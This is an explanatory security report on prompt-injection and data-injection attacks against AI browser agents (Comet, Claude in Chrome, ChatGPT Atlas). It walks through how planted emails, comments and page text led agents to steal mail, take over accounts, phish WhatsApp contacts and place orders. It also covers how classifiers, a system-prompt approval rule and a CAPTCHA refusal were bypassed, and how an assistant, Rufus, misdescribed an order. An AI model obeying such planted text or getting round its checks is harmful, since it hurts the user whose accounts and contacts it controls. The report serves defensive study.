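Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* lists two bypasses of the file block, the January one and an undated one that altered the address differently. Zenity has reported its additional bypasses to Perplexity but does not mention a fix for the undated one. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*, which covers Zenity's talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August 2026, reports that Perplexity has fixed the flaw that let Comet read and write local files. It does not specify which fix it means, so it is unclear whether the undated bypass still works.

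A browser can accept several addresses for the same file, so a filter that compares addresses with a forbidden pattern stops only the forms its developers anticipated. Any other form the browser understands still works, because the browser can still read the disk for the agent. Developers could block this access however the address is written by having Comet check the file after resolving the address and before opening it, or by running the agent in a process that has no permission to read the disk.

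The file block was a hard boundary even though it had gaps. To get past it, an attacker had to find a case that the code did not cover. Once developers know of such a case, they can write a rule that catches it every time, which they cannot do for a persuasive piece of text.

Zenity concludes that, as long as an agent follows untrusted instructions, an attacker can almost always find another way to reach the same target. That is too strong for local files, since Perplexity could remove the agent's access to them completely. The warning is more convincing for other targets, because even a perfect block on local files would not have protected the 1Password vault, which the agent reached over the web.

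### Page text mistaken for a button

Part of the calendar text imitated a button, and the researchers believe Comet treated it as a real one. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), most of them at Seoul National University, tested this kind of confusion directly in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. Their attack, *agent data injection*, needs no instructions.

Many agents read a condensed list of the items on a page, in which each item has a reference label. When the model outputs a label to click, the software looks it up in a separate table, which the model never receives, and clicks the corresponding item on the real page. The list mixes labels assigned by the software with text written by outsiders, such as comments and reviews.

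Suppose the user asks the agent to summarise a product's reviews. An attacker has posted a review containing text formatted like the entry for a button that shows more of the review, but with the label of the button that buys the product. The model chooses this entry to read more, and the software clicks "buy". The agent makes an unwanted purchase while still following the user's task.

Choi and colleagues divide what an agent receives into instructions, trusted data that the software produces, and untrusted data that outsiders can write. In ordinary prompt injection, the model treats the attacker's text almost as part of its instructions, while in agent data injection it treats the text almost as trusted data. The same method works on other kinds of trusted data. The team made coding agents treat an outsider's comment as advice from a software project's maintainer and run a command recommended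 in it.

A conventional program accepts a false entry only if every symbol in it is correct, so developers can usually protect the program by altering special characters in outside text. Models also accept approximate imitations. In tests on six models, imitations of page entries succeeded in 33.3 to 100 per cent of cases, and imitations in JSON, a common format for passing data between programs, succeeded in 31.3 to 43.3 per cent.

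The attack also worked on three real products: Claude in Chrome, the browser agent Nanobrowser, and Google's coding agent Antigravity, which can browse the web. All three numbered their labels in order, so the attacker could work out the target button's label in advance. Claude in Chrome asked the user before clicking, but its message did not identify the button. The attack failed on ChatGPT Atlas because Atlas used random labels.

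Defences against injected instructions gave much less protection against agent data injection. Against the most advanced defences the team tested, ordinary injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7 per cent of the time, while agent data injection succeeded up to 50 per cent. A filter that looks for commands finds none in the false entry. A monitor that compares the agent's actions with the user's request finds no mismatch, because the agent is still trying to read reviews. Random labels help, though Choi and colleagues consider them suitable only for data arranged as names and values. Removing suspicious characters also works, but it makes the agent much less useful.

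These results distinguish two causes of harmful actions that the Comet demonstration did not separate. The attacker may have changed the agent's plan, or the agent may be correctly following its original plan with a false picture of the page. Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages addresses only the first problem. The second kind of attack is more limited, however, because the attacker has to know the agent's format and predict a label, and a single click must be enough to do harm. In the Comet demonstration, the attackers could direct a whole series of actions.

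### WebTrap and the detour in mid-task

A longer series of actions gives an attacker more opportunities to interfere, because the agent reads something new at each step. *WebTrap* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could divert an agent partway through a task and then let it finish what the user had asked for. This attack resembles intent collision, but the researchers measured it in simulated environments and compared it with other attacks.

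The researchers extended two existing prompt-injection benchmarks to control the length of each task. The agent moved through pages or folders until it reached a target and could answer the user's question. The attacker's goal was in a separate restricted area, so the researchers could tell when the agent had strayed from the user's task. They simplified the harmful operations there because an agent that tried them but lacked the skill to finish would otherwise appear safe.

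The attacker could place text at up to three points along the agent's route. The first text looked like a navigation hint and mentioned nothing harmful. In the second, the attacker claimed that the agent had to complete an extra procedure before it could finish the user's task. In the last, at the entrance to the restricted area, the attacker told the agent to carry out the procedure and then return. The attacker knew the layout of the pages that the user's task covered, but not the exact task or the inside of the restricted area.

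The table gives results for tasks on a simulated copy of GitLab, a site for managing software projects, with DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus as the agent's model. The earlier attack is the most successful of the six that Liu and colleagues used for comparison, and its attacker had the advantage of knowing the user's task.

| Task length | Attacker's goal completed, WebTrap | Attacker's goal completed, best earlier attack | User's task completed under WebTrap | User's task completed with no attack |
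|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 66.7% | 58.3% | 75.0% | 95.8% |
| Medium | 58.3% | 25.0% | 41.7% | 91.7% |
| Short | 50.0% | 29.2% | 91.7% | 100.0% |

WebTrap was more successful at every task length, but the evidence that it leaves the user's task intact is weaker. On medium tasks, the agent completed the user's request less than half as often as without an attack. Across all long web tasks, WebTrap achieved both the attacker's goal and the user's in the same run 47.6 per cent of the time, compared with 17.5 per cent for the best earlier attack. On medium tasks, WebTrap's rate fell to 23.8 per cent. The samples also appear small. The GitLab percentages are all multiples of one twenty-fourth, so the difference between long and short tasks may be only four runs.

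Defences made the attack succeed less often, but the agent also completed fewer of the user's tasks. On long GitLab tasks, the attack's success rate fell from 66.7 to 29.2 per cent with a warning in the agent's standing instructions, to 12.5 per cent with a warning repeated at every step, and to 4.2 per cent with piece-by-piece filtering of each page. With these defences, the agent completed 50 to 58 per cent of the user's tasks while under attack, down from 75 per cent. In the file tests, the same filtering stopped the attack completely, but the agent finished none of the user's tasks. The harmful text was presented as part of the work, so it was difficult to remove without removing something the agent needed.

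Liu and colleagues attribute the attack's success partly to *action inertia*, the agent's tendency to continue along the path it has already taken. To measure it, they gave the model histories of different lengths from the file tests, some on the correct path and some on a wrong branch. The model was generally more likely to continue in the same direction when the history was longer. This suggests why an early, harmless-looking hint could help an attacker. By the time the harmful step appears, the agent has a record of following such directions.

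They also asked the model whether each history was correct. As a task went on, the model became worse at recognising that it was on the correct path but better at recognising a mistake on the wrong branch, so the results only partly support their conclusion that its judgement declines. Its tendency to continue on the wrong branch still increased. Poor judgement therefore cannot fully explain the inertia, and an agent might do better if something made it stop and check its route. But the file names on those wrong branches made the mistake increasingly obvious, and an attacker who invents a plausible procedure for accepting a meeting would try to leave no such clue.

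## Claude in Chrome and the user's logged-in sessions

The attack on Comet worked only if the model carried out every step, from leaving the calendar to opening the address that sent the file out. Zenity's *Claude in Chrome* describes a shorter attack on Anthropic's Chrome extension, in which the model's one mistake is to run a piece of code. The code then acts on websites where the user is logged in. Zenity's researchers used it to read the victim's mail, share the victim's Google Drive files with the attacker, and take over accounts at Slack, X and Claude.ai.

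### One request for a summary

Claude in Chrome has a tool that runs JavaScript in the open web page. Developers can use it to debug a site. The researchers first asked Claude openly to use the tool, and Claude made the page display an alert box. They then tried to get the same result in someone else's browser, without access to the conversation.

The researchers emailed the victim an apparent invitation to coffee. The email also contained instructions, some in hidden text and some in an image, and passages that imitated turns of a conversation with Claude. When the user asked Claude to summarise their latest emails, Claude read this one, mistook the imitation for a real message from the user, and ran code as the email instructed. Claude refused to run openly harmful code, even when it was obfuscated, so the researchers put the harmful part where Claude would not read it.

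In *cross-site scripting*, an attacker runs their own script inside another site's page. The browser treats the script as the site's own, so the same-origin policy lets it read whatever the site sends the user. The attacker normally has to find a flaw in that site, but here they needed no flaw in Gmail because Claude's tool can run code on any site. Zenity therefore calls the result *universal* cross-site scripting.

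The script ran inside the Gmail page, where it requested a list of recent messages, fetched the text of each one and sent it all to the attacker's server. Gmail returned the messages because the browser attached the user's session cookies to each request, as it does when the user reads mail. Claude then wrote the summary the user had asked for. Zenity describes the attack's target as the entire inbox. However, Zenity's more technical *Account Takeover via Claude in Chrome* describes a list of recent unread messages, so the attack probably reached only part of the inbox.

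An agent that steals data by browsing has to make a new decision on each page, which gives the model another chance to refuse and a monitor another chance to notice the theft. Claude had no more decisions to make after it started the script, so its training against injection no longer helped. Auto-follow contributed only the first step, and session reuse caused nearly all the damage.

The mail theft was an ordinary-task attack, and it worked even in the extension's "ask before acting" mode. The file-sharing attack was not strictly zero-click in that mode, because the victim first approved a plan that included Google Drive.

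### Why the mailbox opens other accounts

When someone forgets a password, most websites send a code or link to the email address on file. Some, including Claude.ai, let people log in by email without any password. In both cases, the site accepts access to the mailbox as proof of identity, so anyone who can read a person's email can often get into the other accounts registered to that address. Brave's attack on Comet used an emailed code.

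Zenity's researchers did the same thing systematically. They started a login or password reset with the victim's email address, used the script in the victim's browser to get the code from the incoming email, and then used the code to complete the login or reset.

The researchers had a second copy of Claude in Chrome, running on their own server, fill in Slack's sign-in page, which included a CAPTCHA. Claude normally refuses to solve CAPTCHAs, but they got past that refusal too. The script then sent them the code from the victim's email, which let them sign in to Slack from any browser. At X, they requested a password reset and chose a new password, which logged them in and invalidated the owner's old password. At Claude.ai, the script read the login link from the email, so nobody had to click it.

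Zenity considers the Claude.ai takeover the most damaging. The account held the victim's past conversations, uploaded files and any authorised connectors to services such as Google Drive and GitHub. The attacker could keep using those connectors when the victim's computer was off.

After these takeovers, the attacker no longer needs the hijacked agent. They can use an emailed code to log in separately from another machine. The victim then faces ordinary account theft, and uninstalling the extension won't end it.

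A second proof of identity that doesn't go through email, such as a code from an authenticator app, would generally stop an attacker who had only the emailed code. Zenity does not describe one on any of the three accounts. Many sites also email a warning about logins from new devices. The victim might notice the warning in time, but the attacker's script would already be reading that mailbox.

### Why a file share outlasts a password change

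The script also shared every file in the victim's Google Drive with the attacker's Google account, with permission to edit them. Zenity's researchers wanted access that would last. Stealing mail gives the attacker only the messages that exist at the time, but a share remains after the victim changes the password, ends all sessions and resets two-factor authentication.

The attacker's access continues after the victim changes their password because Google stores each file's sharing settings separately from the password and session cookie. The password and cookie establish who is making a request, while the sharing settings list the accounts that may open the file. The attack adds the attacker's account to that list, and the attacker logs in to that account with their own password. Changing the victim's password doesn't alter the list, because if it did, every password change would also cut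 off colleagues with whom the victim shares files.

To end the access, the victim has to think to check the sharing settings, then remove the attacker's account from each file. Removing it doesn't recover copies the attacker has already made or undo edits. An organisation can configure Google Workspace, the business version of these services, to forbid sharing with outside accounts. That would have blocked this step, because Google's servers enforce the rule whatever the browser sends.

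Other changes, such as a rule that forwards incoming mail, an extra recovery address, or permission for an outside app, also remain after the session ends. Cleaning up after an attack on a browser agent therefore requires reviewing what the account did while the attacker controlled the agent, as well as logging out everywhere.

### Cookie protections in the user's own browser

Browsers protect session cookies against specific kinds of theft and misuse. These protections don't stop Zenity's attack because the requests come from the victim's own browser, on pages of the real site.

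The *HttpOnly* setting hides a cookie's value from scripts because attackers using ordinary cross-site scripting often copied the cookie and used it on their own machines. But the browser still attaches an HttpOnly cookie to requests that a script makes, because many sites' own scripts need to fetch the user's data. Zenity's script could therefore request messages from Gmail and read the replies without knowing the session cookie's value. For the Drive step, the script did read one cookie, which it used to sign its requests. Google leaves that cookie readable because its own pages sign requests the same way.

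*SameSite* is a cookie setting that defends against cross-site request forgery by withholding the cookie from requests that begin on another website. Its "strict" form covers all such requests, while "lax" makes an exception when, for example, the user follows a link to the site. In Zenity's attack, Claude ran the code in Gmail's own page, so the requests began on the same site and SameSite did not withhold the cookies. SameSite also doesn't separate Gmail from Google Drive, because it compares registered domains and both belong to google.com.

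*Device-bound sessions* are a newer defence against copied cookies. The browser creates a cryptographic key, preferably in hardware from which nobody can extract it, and the site issues cookies that expire quickly. To get the next cookie, the browser has to prove that it still has the key, so a thief who copies a cookie to another computer soon loses access. But Claude works in the browser that has the key, and that browser renews the cookie no matter who is directing the agent. Device binding would not have prevented the Slack takeover either, because the attacker used the emailed code to start a new session, which Slack would have bound to the attacker's device.

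Many sites also check for logins from unfamiliar locations or devices. These checks are unlikely to flag the script's activity, which comes from the victim's own device and network address, but they are more likely to flag the attacker signing in to Slack from elsewhere.

These measures let a site establish that a request comes from the right browser and the right page. That was good evidence that the user wanted the request made when only a person could operate the browser, but it is much weaker evidence when an agent can too. A site can still ask for something the session doesn't supply, such as a touch on a physical security key before it shares a whole Drive. Asking for the password again is less reliable because a password manager may fill it in, as 1Password's extension did for Comet.

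### ShadowPrompt and the trusted subdomain

ShadowPrompt, the zero-click attack that The Hacker News reported in March 2026, exposed the same sessions to any malicious page the victim visited. Koi Security, which sells tools for monitoring browser extensions, demonstrated a page that used Claude to steal a lasting access token for the victim's Gmail, Drive and contacts.

Anthropic built the extension to accept messages from claude.ai and its subdomains so that the site could start a demonstration task for new users. One of those subdomains hosted CAPTCHA software from an outside supplier, Arkose Labs. Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi, found an old version of the software still on the server. That version accepted text from any website and displayed it in a way that let it run as a script. An attacker's page could load the old version in an invisible frame and send Claude a request from that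 subdomain.

The attacker's request reached Claude as if it came from the user, so training a model to distrust web content would not have helped, and neither would filters that scan the pages it reads. A monitor that compared Claude's actions with the user's request would have compared them with the attacker's request instead. Claude could still have refused a request that looked harmful in itself, but an attacker could ask for something the user might want, such as sending an email.

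Koi reported the flaw on 26 December 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On 15 January 2026, Anthropic released a version of the extension that accepted messages only from the exact address claude.ai, which stopped Koi's attack. Anthropic closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later because the old CAPTCHA software still endangered people who had not updated the extension. Arkose Labs fixed its software on 19 February.

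ShadowPrompt was a conventional bug that Anthropic could fix by correcting a rule in the extension's code, but the new rule also had a limitation. In *Claude's Chrome extension vulnerable to exploitation despite a fix*, Shrivastava describes a later flaw, ClaudeBleed, which the security company LayerX reported to Anthropic in April 2026. Another extension in the victim's browser could run a script on claude.ai, and Claude's extension accepted that script's messages because it checked which site a message came from but not what had put the script there.

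Anthropic responded in May by limiting such messages to nine fixed tasks, but forged clicks could still start those tasks in July, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Say Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extensions Trigger Gmail Reads* (2026). Both later attacks require a malicious extension in the victim's browser, so they are harder to carry out than ShadowPrompt.

### Anthropic's response to Zenity

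Zenity sent its first report on 27 December 2025, one day after Koi, but Anthropic closed it a month later as "informative", a status that HackerOne, the platform for such reports, uses for useful information that doesn't call for a fix. Zenity had sent a second report on 12 January that added the account takeovers. HackerOne closed it the next day as a duplicate, and Anthropic later said it was ineligible for its disclosure programme. Zenity writes that the risks "persist to this day", and SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* also describes the findings as unpatched.

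Anthropic's decision is defensible. The company had already publicly acknowledged that its extension was vulnerable to prompt injection, a weakness that no single code fix would remove. The second report also began with the same injection and tool as the first. But the attack depended on a design choice Anthropic could change, which let Claude run code on a page without the approval it needed to work on a new site. Requiring approval for each script, or offering the tool only to developers, would have made this attack much harder, though prompt injection would have remained possible.

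Anthropic has instead strengthened its general safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (August 2026) describes how the company trains its models on a growing library of attacks. Separate detectors called probes scan what the agent reads. If a probe finds a likely injection, the system warns Claude to treat the content with suspicion. A classifier then compares each action Claude is about to take with the user's original request and blocks actions that don't match. With this classifier in place, Anthropic now lets Claude act without asking each time, though users can switch back to manual approval.

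The classifier is the safeguard most likely to stop Zenity's attack, because summarising emails doesn't require running code from a stranger. But it is still a soft boundary, and it could be fooled in the same way as the model if it judges code by what the code appears to do. Anthropic doesn't discuss Zenity's attack in the announcement, and Zenity doesn't date its last test, so it is unclear whether the attack works against the current extension.

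Anthropic's advice to users is more cautious than its product announcement. The announcement recommends the extension for internal dashboards and vendor portals, which Claude can reach "using your existing logins". *Use Claude in Chrome safely* strongly advises against using the extension with work accounts that hold sensitive company data, and suggests a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts. Such a profile would have protected the victim in Zenity's test, but Claude can't summarise a user's Gmail from a profile that is logged out of it.

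Zenity sells security for AI agents and carried out its attack as a demonstration. Neither Zenity nor Koi identifies a real victim. Anthropic lists real-world monitoring as one source for its library of attacks, which suggests it has seen injection attempts outside tests, but it gives no examples.

### Anthropic's measured injection rates

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures on prompt injection. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared the major developers and found that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, for attacks through connectors, and that Google published no injection results for Gemini 3. The table shows results from Anthropic's own browser tests. Willison (2025) quoted the earliest figures, from Anthropic's announcement of the extension's pilot, and called 11.2 per cent "a catastrophic failure rate".

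| Published | Model | Attacks used | Success without added safeguards | Success with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Pilot version | Anthropic's first test | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Automated attacker | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| August 2026 | Opus 4.5 | Stronger attacks from professional testers | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| August 2026 | Opus 5 | Stronger attacks from professional testers | 3.8% | 0% |
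| August 2026 | Fable 5 | Stronger attacks from professional testers | Not stated | 0.3% |

For the November 2025 test, Anthropic used a program that combined known injection techniques and had 100 attempts in each simulated environment. Of the individual attacks the model encountered, 1.4 per cent succeeded. The share of environments in which the attacker eventually got through could be much higher. Anthropic wrote at the time that a rate of about 1 per cent was still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune.

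By August 2026, no attack in the original test succeeded against Anthropic's newest models, even without the added safeguards, so the company replaced it with a harder test. With the best safeguards available in November 2025, Opus 4.5 had a failure rate of 1.4 per cent in the old test and 16.7 per cent in the new one. Anthropic also changed the model's reasoning setting and the way it graded results, but the stronger attacks probably explain most of the difference. The 1.4 per cent figure covers only the attacks Anthropic had at the time, just as the zero for Opus 5 covers only those of August 2026, and someone may still find stronger ones.

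The improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 is real, however, because both models faced the same harder test. Without added safeguards, the attack success rate fell from 17.6 to 3.8 per cent. Probes alone did little to protect Opus 4.5, but the newer probes and the action classifier together stopped every remaining attack on Opus 5. Anthropic says all the successful attacks on Fable 5 were in low-severity scenarios.

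Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the more recent Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model does about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test it covers. If this holds for the full browser product, the current rate of successful attacks in Anthropic's tests is at or close to zero. The company also cautions that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. It has since released further models, announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

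Results from outside the browser are less reassuring. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a general prompt injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0 per cent of cases, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, was less resistant than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. Most of its remaining weakness was in tasks where the model operates a graphical interface, as screenshot-based browser agents do.

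### A low rate over many attempts

An attacker can send many emails at almost no cost, so the chance that a single one succeeds is only part of the risk. Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of another, then all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one success is therefore

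1 − (1 − p)^n.

If an attack has a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt (p = 1%), the chance that it succeeds at least once in 100 attempts (n = 100) is 1 − 0.99^100 = 1 − 0.366, or about 63 per cent. The next table shows the formula's results for several rates, including the limit of 0.08 per cent that Anthropic's safety guidance gives for Opus 4.8 in internal tests.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
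|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2% (pilot, August 2025) | 69.5% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1.4% (Opus 4.5, November 2025) | 13.2% | 75.6% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.3% (Fable 5, August 2026) | 3.0% | 26.0% | 95.0% |
| 0.08% (upper limit for Opus 4.8) | 0.8% | 7.7% | 55.1% |

An attempt counts only if the agent reads the attacker's text, so a thousand emails sent to a user who never asks the agent for a summary would not count.

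Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula often overestimates the chance that at least one succeeds. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for strong attacks on that model. A single attempt succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. At least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6 per cent of the time, fairly close to the 38 per cent the formula predicts. With 100 attempts, the rate was 63 per cent, well below the predicted 99 per cent.

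The likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. If an attack always works in one situation out of a hundred and never works in the rest, its average success rate is 1 per cent, but repeating it in the same situation gains the attacker nothing. Real cases lie between this extreme and full independence. VentureBeat reported another set of results from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, in which a single attack on an agent using a graphical interface succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt the figure had reached 78.6 per cent, although 200 independent attempts would almost certainly have produced a success. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

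The formula can also give too low a figure, because attackers learn from their failures, which raises p. This happened while Radware refined its ShadowLeak email. An attacker can do this testing on their own account, so the victim may receive only the finished version. But Anthropic adds successful attacks to its training library, which should lower p for anyone who tries them later.

Attempts are also linked when an attacker sends the same text to many people. Suppose 10,000 users ask the same version of an agent to read the text, and the average success rate is 1 per cent. The expected number of victims is 100, whether or not the attempts are independent. If they are independent, the actual number will be close to 100. If the text tends to work on either nearly everyone or nearly no one, there will usually be no victims, but there is a small chance of thousands. An attack with a low average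 success rate can therefore still carry a small risk of a very large incident.

The Decoder reports that Opus 5 had no failures across 129 browser scenarios, but p could still be above zero. If n independent trials produce no successful attacks, the standard upper limit for p is roughly 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. So if those scenarios were independent samples of what an agent might meet, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3 per cent of cases. Anthropic's repeated attempts within a scenario provide more evidence about that scenario, but little about situations the test left out. The limit also assumes that real attackers use the same kinds of attack as the testers, and Opus 4.5's results in the two tests show how much can change when they don't.

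## ChatGPT Atlas, the planted comment and stored memory

Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome depended on a tool that runs code in any open page. OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas on 21 October 2025 without such a tool and with other limits on what its agent could do. Zenity Labs calls Atlas the most hardened agentic browser it has tested. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes how the researchers still used comments on the social network X to make Atlas message a victim's WhatsApp contacts and order goods from Amazon for the attacker.

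### What OpenAI ruled out in advance

Atlas could not click or type on websites until the user switched on agent mode. Zenity Labs' *Exploring the Risks of ChatGPT's Atlas Browser* contrasts this with Comet, where the model decides when to act. In agent mode, Atlas users chose between logged-in mode, which gave the agent their existing sessions, and logged-out mode, which didn't. In logged-out mode, the agent reached Gmail's login page and could not continue without the user. Atlas kept the user's first choice as the default, so someone who needed logged-in mode for their first task would probably keep using it for tasks that didn't need it.

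OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT Atlas*, list further limits on agent mode. ChatGPT could not run code in the browser, download files or install extensions. It also could not open the user's files or other apps, use saved passwords or autofill data, or read or write its memories of the user. A week after the launch, OpenAI gave the agent a clipboard separate from the user's.

Several of these limits would have stopped attacks on other browsers. Atlas's agent couldn't open files, so it couldn't search the disk as Comet did, and it couldn't run code, so it couldn't start a script inside Gmail. But it could still click and type on any site where the user was logged in, and Zenity's two attacks on Atlas needed only that.

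### A comment under a popular post

A comment under a popular post can reach anyone who sends an agent to that thread, whereas an invitation or email goes to a chosen victim. In Zenity's test, the user asked Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X. Atlas read the researchers' comment below the post and followed it to their website, which looked like the newsletter's sign-up page. The page listed a few extra sign-up steps to complete in WhatsApp Web. Atlas opened WhatsApp Web, where the user was logged in, read the contact list and sent every contact a phishing message.

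The researchers chose a request that made auto-follow look normal. Signing up for a newsletter usually means following a link to an unfamiliar site and filling in a form, unlike summarising a page, which was the request in Brave's test on Comet. Atlas was therefore doing what the user wanted until it opened WhatsApp. This was another case of intent collision, with the agent treating the attacker's steps as part of the user's task.

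Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* points out that the attack involved no flaw in WhatsApp and left its encryption intact. End-to-end encryption protects messages between users' devices, but Atlas was working at one end, in a session that could already read and send them. The contacts received a message that really came from the account of someone they knew, which makes phishing more convincing.

The message asked the contacts to sign up for the newsletter too, and The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* (2026) describes the attack as worm-like. A computer worm spreads from machine to machine by itself, but this attack would spread further only if a contact passed the link to a browser agent that was also vulnerable and logged in to WhatsApp. Gulf News describes adoption of such browsers as modest, so most attacks would probably stop after one step, although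 the contacts could still fall for ordinary phishing.

Zenity Labs calls both attacks on Atlas zero-click, and both rely on the user giving the agent an ordinary task. The victim had to be using the logged-in version of agent mode and had to ask for something from the thread containing the planted comment. An attacker can make this more likely by commenting under many popular posts. Zenity Labs does not report how often the attack worked once Atlas had read the comment.

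### The soft boundaries

Atlas resisted more than Comet had. A page that spelled out the attacker's instructions had worked against Comet, but Atlas identified a similar page as a hacking demonstration and refused to continue. The researchers then found four defences in the WhatsApp attack and eventually got past all of them.

One classifier checked whether the page on screen looked malicious, another checked for wording typical of injected instructions, and a third checked whether the user meant the agent to act on a sensitive site. When Atlas first reached WhatsApp Web, the ribbon that marks the agent's work turned from blue to red, and Atlas stopped without explanation. The researchers suspected a fixed block on WhatsApp's address, but Atlas did act there in other circumstances, so they concluded that this block also came from a classifier.

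The last defence was a rule in Atlas's system prompt requiring the model to get the user's approval before sending a message for them. To the user, this would look like an approval step built into the browser, but it happened only if the model started it. The rule was in the same sequence of text as the attacker's page, and the text on that page led the model to treat approval as unnecessary. If program code had intercepted the message and waited for the user to press a button outside the web page, no text on the page could have supplied the approval.

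Atlas had classified WhatsApp as sensitive, but the only lasting effect was that the ribbon turned red and stayed red while Atlas sent the messages. A user who was watching could have noticed the colour and paused the agent at any time.

Defences that make similar judgements tend to fail together, because a story that makes the attacker's steps look like part of the user's task can get past more than one of them. The chance of an attack getting past all four defences is therefore likely to be higher than one in 10,000, which is what it would be if each missed one attack in ten and they failed independently. That figure also doesn't account for Zenity's researchers testing each defence in turn and changing their approach until they got past it.

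The table sorts Atlas's defences into hard and soft boundaries. It classifies the first five based on Zenity's tests and the last two based on OpenAI's description.

| Defence | Type of boundary | Result in Zenity's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for malicious pages | Soft | Stopped the first attempt, then gave way |
| Classifier for injected instructions | Soft | Stopped early versions, then gave way |
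| Check on the user's intent at sensitive sites | Soft | Stopped Atlas at WhatsApp Web, then gave way |
| Rule to ask before sending a message | Soft | Stopped even a direct request, then gave way |
| Block on the final purchase button | Hard | Held |
| No code, downloads, file access or saved passwords | Hard | Neither attack needed them |
| Logged-out mode | Hard, once the user chose it | Not in use |

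### The Amazon order and Rufus

The second attack, which also began with a comment on X and a harmless request, ran into the purchase block. Atlas went to Amazon, where the user was logged in, put a tablet in the cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's, all without resistance. It stopped at the final purchase button. The researchers spent a couple of days trying to make it continue, and it stopped every time. They inferred from this behaviour that the limit was in Atlas's code, which is reasonable because each of the other defences had failed when they changed their approach.

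Amazon's AI shopping assistant, Rufus, can place an order for whatever is in the cart. Atlas asked Rufus to complete the purchase, and Rufus did. The researchers did not need to inject instructions into Rufus, because the request came through the customer's chat box in the customer's own session, and Rufus treated it as the customer's. Rufus's reply also described the order incorrectly, as an Xbox that would arrive on Monday, so the chat would have misled a victim who read it afterwards.

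OpenAI had blocked one purchase button, but Amazon offers other ways to buy, so the agent could still place an order charged to the victim and sent to the attacker. Perplexity's file block on Comet had a similar gap, but that gap is easier to close because developers can check which file an address leads to. A rule about purchase buttons doesn't apply when the agent types a sentence into a chat box and another company's software turns it into an order.

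OpenAI could have stopped Atlas from sending messages to Rufus, but other shops, banks and airlines have assistants too, and a browser maker can't know what each of them can do. An agent that can type freely can use any power a site gives its assistant. To limit the outcome, the check has to be at a point that every route passes through. For an Amazon order, that is Amazon's servers, which process the purchase whether it comes from the button or from Rufus. Amazon could, for example, require the customer to use a separate device to approve the first order to a new address.

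Atlas could also have stopped earlier, before changing the delivery address. Without that change, the victim would have received an unwanted tablet, which would have been a mistaken purchase rather than theft. Zenity Labs mentions no defence against the address change.

The demonstration also leaves out some difficulties a real thief would face. A victim who noticed the order confirmation might cancel the order before it shipped, and the delivery address would give investigators a lead. The WhatsApp attack has no such delay, because the contacts receive the messages as soon as Atlas sends them.

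### Instructions saved in ChatGPT's memory

Zenity's planted comments influenced Atlas during a single task, but an attacker who can change an assistant's memory can also influence later tasks. ChatGPT's memory stores details such as the user's preferences and current projects, which ChatGPT uses in later conversations. A false memory may influence the model more than a sentence on a web page would, because it reaches the model as something the user wanted it to know. It does not, however, unlock an account as a session cookie does.

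In October 2025, shortly after Atlas launched, LayerX reported finding a way to write to this memory from a malicious website. The victim, already logged in to ChatGPT, clicks a link to the attacker's page. The page makes the victim's browser send a request to ChatGPT, and the browser attaches the victim's login to it. ChatGPT accepts the request as the victim's own and stores the attacker's instructions. The next time the victim asks for something, ChatGPT may act on those instructions.

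This was cross-site request forgery. LayerX withheld the technical details, so it is unclear which of the usual protections failed. The model did not decide to save the memory. The rule that Atlas's agent could not write ChatGPT memories did not prevent the attack, because the request went from the attacker's page to ChatGPT without involving the agent. As with the Amazon order, OpenAI had blocked one way of producing the outcome but not another.

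This is a one-click attack, because the victim has to click the attacker's link. The false memory is stored in the victim's account, so it carries over to every device and browser where they use ChatGPT. A memory planted through a home computer could affect work done in the office.

In LayerX's demonstration, a user asked ChatGPT to write a program, and the script it produced included extra lines that fetched code from the attacker's server and tried to run it with elevated privileges. ChatGPT added a mild warning, which LayerX considers easy to miss. LayerX describes the flaw as allowing remote code execution, but the malicious code does not run until the user runs the script, so the danger is greatest for people who run generated programs without reading them.

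The flaw affected ChatGPT users on any browser, but LayerX argued that Atlas users were at particular risk because Atlas logs them in to ChatGPT by default and rarely blocks phishing pages. The first reason is fairly weak, since many people who use ChatGPT in Chrome also stay logged in. LayerX tested the second by opening 103 real malicious pages in Atlas, which blocked 5.8 per cent of them. Chrome had blocked 47 per cent and Edge 53 per cent in the same test. LayerX summarised this as Atlas users being "up to 90% more vulnerable". Atlas let through about 80 per cent more attacks than Chrome and 100 per cent more than Edge, so the 90 per cent figure is roughly the average of the two. The test used one collection of pages, chosen by a company that sells browser security, and did not measure how often users encounter such pages.

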